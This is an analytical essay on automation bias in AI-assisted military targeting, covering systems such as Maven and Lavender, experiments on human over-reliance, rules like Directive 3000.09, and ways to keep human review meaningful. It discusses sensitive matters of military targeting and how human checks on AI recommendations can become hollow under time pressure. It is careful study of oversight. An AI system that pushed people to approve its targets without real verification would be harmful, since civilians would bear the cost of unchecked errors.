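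Only half of the experiment was easy to prepare for, because governments disagreed about what had happened. The United States and several European countries said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said that the air force had bombed a rebel store of gas.

One group could use deepCOM, a program built around a language model. It answers questions in ordinary language with references to the articles, summarises each paragraph in a sentence, and highlights names, places and dates. The other group had the same articles without these functions. Under time pressure, the group with deepCOM wrote better assessments and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts, but it was not more confident in its sources. This is mildly reassuring, because a tool that raised users' confidence more than their accuracy would be dangerous.

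This is one of very few published experiments on work close to an intelligence analyst's, and it found a benefit. But with about 15 people in each group, it could reliably detect only large effects. Agreement with experts is also a weaker standard than being correct, especially about an event that governments still dispute. One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

The choice of event may have improved the software's results. The attack took place in 2017 and was covered so widely that the language model's training data probably included it. Nitzl and colleagues mention that, with some settings, the model's summaries added too much information from outside the articles. Such additions will often be correct for a well-known event and make the answers look better, but they are likely to be wrong for an event too recent to be in the training data.

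The paper also warns that AI is of limited use with ambiguous and contradictory information, which is what intelligence analysts mostly deal with. The experiment did not plant errors in the software's answers, so it measures how much a working tool helps but not how often analysts would notice a faulty one. A version in which deepCOM left out the articles giving the Syrian account, or attributed them to the wrong government, would have measured both.

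### Months of routine use

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, the harm from steady reliability became clear only after the first ten minutes. A survey this short might therefore end at about the time complacency begins.

Short surveys also give people little chance to learn how reliable the machine is. Participants in the aircraft experiment were not told during the test rounds whether the advice had been right. An officer who uses Maven every day forms an opinion from hundreds of recommendations. If one in 100 is wrong and he notices half of the errors, he will see one mistake in every 200 recommendations and conclude that the system errs half as often as it does. If his unit never finds out what was in the buildings it bombed, he may overestimate the system even more. None of the experiments above can show whether such an officer ends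 up trusting the machine more than the cadets did or, after one memorable failure, less.

A ten-question survey also cannot reproduce fatigue, a superior who wants more targets, or colleagues who all approve quickly. These conditions could make people rely on the machine's advice more or less. A survey participant loses nothing by accepting bad advice, whereas an officer who knows that lives depend on his answer may check more carefully. He may also accept advice more readily because he wants someone or something else to share the responsibility.

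Routine use may also weaken the skills people need to work without the machine, as Bainbridge warned. The nearest recent measurement comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics had introduced software that puts a box around suspicious tissue in the live video, much as Maven's detectors do around vehicles, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

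In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 such examinations, so if the software caused the drop, it weakened a well-established skill within a few months.

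The study was observational, however, and the clinics changed in other ways. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without the software, 74% more than before. Busier doctors may look less carefully. In the examinations with the software, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the 28.4% rate the same doctors had originally achieved alone. Such software usually helps doctors to find more, so this drop would be odd unless they were more hurried, the later patients were healthier, or the loss of skill was too large for the software to offset. Bainbridge's argument makes some loss of skill seem likely to me, but this study can't separate its effect from that of the heavier workload.

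Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said they usually followed along in their heads while the automation flew did better. If intelligence work is similar, an analyst who has used Maven for years may still recognise a launcher but be less able to keep a picture of the whole region in her head.

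No comparable measurement of military intelligence analysts seems to be public. A figure published in 2024 could serve as a rough baseline: people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified 84% of tanks. The corps could repeat the test without Maven, using images of similar difficulty. Many of the original analysts will have moved to other posts, so a lower score might reflect less experience rather than lost skill. To distinguish the two, the corps would also need to test equally experienced people who had never used Maven. Such people will become harder to find as more units adopt it.

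## Rules that require human judgement, and measures meant to keep it effective

Governments have made rules about human judgement without waiting for such measurements. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023. Both versions require engineers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

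The directive doesn't define "appropriate" levels of human judgement. CNAS (2023) describes the phrase as central to the American position in United Nations talks, while Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying it when it revised the directive. American diplomats have argued that the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. This is reasonable for a policy that covers both Patriot batteries and drones, but it leaves inspectors without a measurable standard.

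The phrase is also mainly a requirement for designers. A system can meet it by allowing an officer to exercise judgement, even if he approves 80 targets an hour without thinking about any of them. According to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, the directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, though it is unclear how much care is appropriate.

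### Whether the directive covers targeting software

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven does not fire weapons itself, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it. A lawyer could object that the Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system includes related equipment, and that Maven can send a target directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer.

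Winning that argument might change little. The directive, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets "that have been selected by an operator". An officer who approves a recommendation has presumably selected the target, even if software found it and ranked it first. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab seem to fit this definition. Semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need the review by senior officials that the directive requires for autonomous ones. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

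The Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting the directive. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst, who complained in May 2026 that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, so the update was due by 3 September, but no new version seems to be public.

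### Other rules and the duty to verify

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly includes decision-support systems but isn't legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. They quote its provision that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

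A United Nations group of government experts has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons. In its May 2025 draft, the group asked states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This is broader than training, but the draft concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a person's intervention, so it would not cover Lavender, whose output officers had to approve. Neither passage mentions algorithm aversion.

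The law of armed conflict applies whatever tools an army uses. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

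This duty covers planners as well as the officer who gives final approval, so it applies to the stages of work that Maven automates. But it requires only what is "feasible", which governments usually take to mean practically possible under the circumstances, including military ones. A planner with 45 seconds for a target can do everything feasible and still learn almost nothing about it. Critics can reply that a command shouldn't be able to use the shortage of time as an excuse if it set the deadline or dismissed the people who would have checked. That seems right to me as a matter of responsibility, but lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to earlier decisions about staff and equipment.

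A bill in the US Senate comes closer to specifying what a person needs. The Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgement, whereas the directive requires only that systems be designed to allow it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and they would get adequate monitoring data. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

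The committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses, which could preserve some of the cases in which a crew correctly held fire. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work under realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The same draft, which in June was a committee text and not yet law, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

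These provisions mostly require a person who is present, trained and responsible. None sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. The Senate draft addresses information and the ability to stop a system, but a person who can stop a system may still be unable to refuse a superior who wants more targets.

### Minutes per target

The time available for review is easy to calculate:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ targets per day

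A targeting cell of 20 people, as in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, would have 7,200 minutes of review time a day if each person spent six hours on review.

| Arrangement | Targets a day | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, one for each target | 50 | 144 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, one for each target | 1,000 | 7.2 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, two independent checks of each target | 1,000 | 3.6 minutes for each check |
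| One commander personally approves everything | 1,000 | about 22 seconds |

The last figure is close to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each junior target. A commander need not be careless to reach it.

Difficult targets can also take much longer than the average, which leaves less time for the rest. If 100 of the 1,000 targets need 45 minutes each, they take up 4,500 minutes and leave reviewers three minutes for each of the other 900. Reviewers also have to recognise within those three minutes which targets are difficult.

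A rule could reverse the same calculation by setting a minimum checking time for each target. If every target needed 30 minutes of checking, the 20 reviewers could handle 240 a day, and a commander who wanted 1,000 would need 84 reviewers. A fixed minimum would waste time on obvious targets, such as a missile launcher in plain view. But a rule could at least require a command to state how many minutes per target its plan allows, so that an inspector could tell whether review was possible at all.

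Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make having time to check a system's output part of the definition of automation bias. They argue that if officers using Lavender could not reasonably have verified its suggestions, their errors were not automation bias. They call such cases wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. On this view, the measures below can help only where a reviewer already has time to act on her doubts.

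### Training and experience of failure

The declaration calls for training, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues taught students about automation bias before a simulated flight. These students followed wrong advice from the system less often, but were as likely as untrained students to miss events that it did not flag. Pairs did no better than people working alone, which is discouraging for armies that rely on a second person's approval.

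Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested the same idea with professional aircrews in 2001. Neither training nor display prompts to verify automated information had an effect.

Letting people experience a failure may work better than describing it. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 students manage a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but even their checking was incomplete.

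General experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions from AI, but not enough. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and others in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were right about 80% and 20% of the time.

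The lower rate of automation bias among West Point cadets doesn't prove that training reduces the bias, since training was only one of several differences between the cadets and the public. An army could test the effect of training directly by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class.

### Confidence scores and explanations

When a machine displays its confidence in each judgement, the user can decide case by case whether to rely on it. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 flight instructors in 2006. An aid helped them recognise where ice was building up on a simulated aircraft, because the correct response depends on the location. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a first response that wasn't working.

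This is good evidence from skilled people, though they could soon tell from their aircraft whether a response had worked. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found less benefit in 2020, when members of the public used a program to predict strangers' incomes. Seeing the program's confidence made people follow it more selectively, but their final answers were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the program lacks, so that they can correct it when its confidence is low.

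A confidence score could also mislead. A score from the software that recognises buildings would not have shown that the Minab record was years out of date, so the date of the last check would have been more useful.

Explanations often make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions and classified reviews with AI help, and explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This adds to the doubt that explanations improved anyone's judgement in the Israeli experiment.

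In experiments with 731 people, mostly involving mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do reduce reliance on wrong answers when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out alone, as a highlighted path through a difficult maze does. For the launcher analyst, a link to the image with the raised missile marked on it would presumably be more useful than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence.

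### Judging before seeing the advice

Another method hides the machine's answer until the person has given her own. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 199 people who had to find substitutes for ingredients high in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. Taken together, people in these groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants disliked the most effective designs most.

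Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this method with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The extra step didn't slow them down. The method seems to increase people's independence, which helps only if they are good enough at the task.

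In the aircraft experiments with the public and the cadets, everyone identified the aircraft before getting advice. The results may therefore understate automation bias in systems that show a label first, as Maven does when it draws a box around a truck.

A target reviewer can't make a fully independent choice when software has already selected the site, but she could still look at a recent image and write down what the building appears to be before opening the record. At Minab, this would have prevented the words "naval facility" from influencing what the reviewer saw. It would not have helped if the image was too old or blurred, and nobody seems to have published a test of the idea on targeting staff.

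### Planted errors

Airport screeners already see artificial weapons among real luggage. The best support for the method is a 2007 series of experiments in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to get people to miss fewer rare targets. Several attempts failed, but people stayed more willing to report rare targets if they had short periods in which targets were common and they got feedback after each answer.

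In target review, wrong recommendations are rare, and reviewers have to find them. A command could add 10 false entries to each day's 1,000, chosen to look like real mistakes, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. This would take about 1% of their time. After ten days, it would also give a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss such errors. If they missed 30 of the 100 planted errors, their true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 22% and 40%.

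Results from airport screening can't show how well planted entries would work in reviewing military targets, where they would also be much more dangerous. If a reviewer approves a planted entry and the software fails to remove it, the test could end in a real strike. Testing would be safer in exercises, or in a copy of the review queue not connected to weapons, although reviewers might then know they were being tested.

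### Arguing against the recommendation

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which she knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and consider the strong form worse in another way, because she hands over a judgement she has a duty to make.

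In a 1992 flight simulation, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Following the automated checklist without looking at the instruments would have shown weak automation bias, while following it after seeing that the instruments contradicted it would have shown strong bias.

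The distinction is useful because a person who hasn't looked at the evidence needs to see it, while one who has looked needs a reason to take it seriously. But it can be hard to apply, because someone who follows a very reliable machine despite one weak contrary sign may be weighing the evidence correctly.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to make users stop and think. A "reflection machine" questions the user about her decision. It might ask the launcher analyst what else the long object could be, and what she would expect to see nearby in that case. A "defeater" is a reason to doubt a conclusion, such as a note that a colleague reported a decoy at the same farm in the spring. They expect these tools to reduce both forms of bias, but their argument is philosophical and they present no experiment to support it.

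Existing evidence gives some reason for caution. The prompts in the 2001 aircrew study had no effect, though they were simpler than a reflection machine. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a test of a technique for checking evidence against several competing explanations. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The technique had mixed effects on analysts' tendency to favour their first explanation, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts who used it also skipped some steps.

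Defeaters seem more promising to me than general questions because they can add information. Asking a planner whether she was sure about the Minab site might have led her to reread the same wrong record, but showing her the painted football pitch would have given her a reason to change her mind. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after the strike work similarly.

### The case for speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

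*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice of the hearing, identifies decision-support systems as part of the problem. The five witnesses it lists came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a company that sells targeting software, so the argument for speed has to come from other sources.

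In May, Michael had given the example of a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys. A reviewer who spent a minute arguing against the computer's recommendation would use up most of that time. Failing to fire can also kill people, as it did in 1991, when 28 American soldiers died in the barracks.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, questions whether human control always makes a system safer. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible for the aircraft. Kahn argues that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security,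 and that armed forces should rely on testing, training and clear procedures instead.

The hearing's witnesses also doubted that approval is enough, so the disagreement is mainly about what to add to it. The catapult suits automation because the computer does one narrow task under known conditions, and everyone on deck sees at once if it fails. An army may never learn that it destroyed the wrong building, so it has much weaker grounds for deciding that people should not intervene.

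Military planners expect the pace to increase. The Bloomberg report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter in the targeting doctrine of April 2026. The chapter predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be at least level 6 on the ten-level scale, where a person has limited time to veto an action. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, since the chapter is about the future.

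Extra checks have drawbacks even when nobody is about to fire a missile. A two-minute prompt on each of 1,000 targets would take 2,000 of the 20 reviewers' combined 7,200 minutes, leaving 5.2 minutes per target for everything else. If the prompt rarely turned up anything, reviewers would probably learn to click through it, or go back to tools that were slower and worse. And if fewer correct targets were approved in time, any launchers among those not approved could fire.

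The acceptable delay depends largely on the target. A launcher may drive away within minutes, but a building listed for years as a naval facility will usually still be there the next day. Even then, a commander may want to hit it in the first hours of a war, before the enemy can move people and weapons out. But staff could do most of the checking before the war starts, when the only drawback of an extra half-hour per building is the time it takes them.
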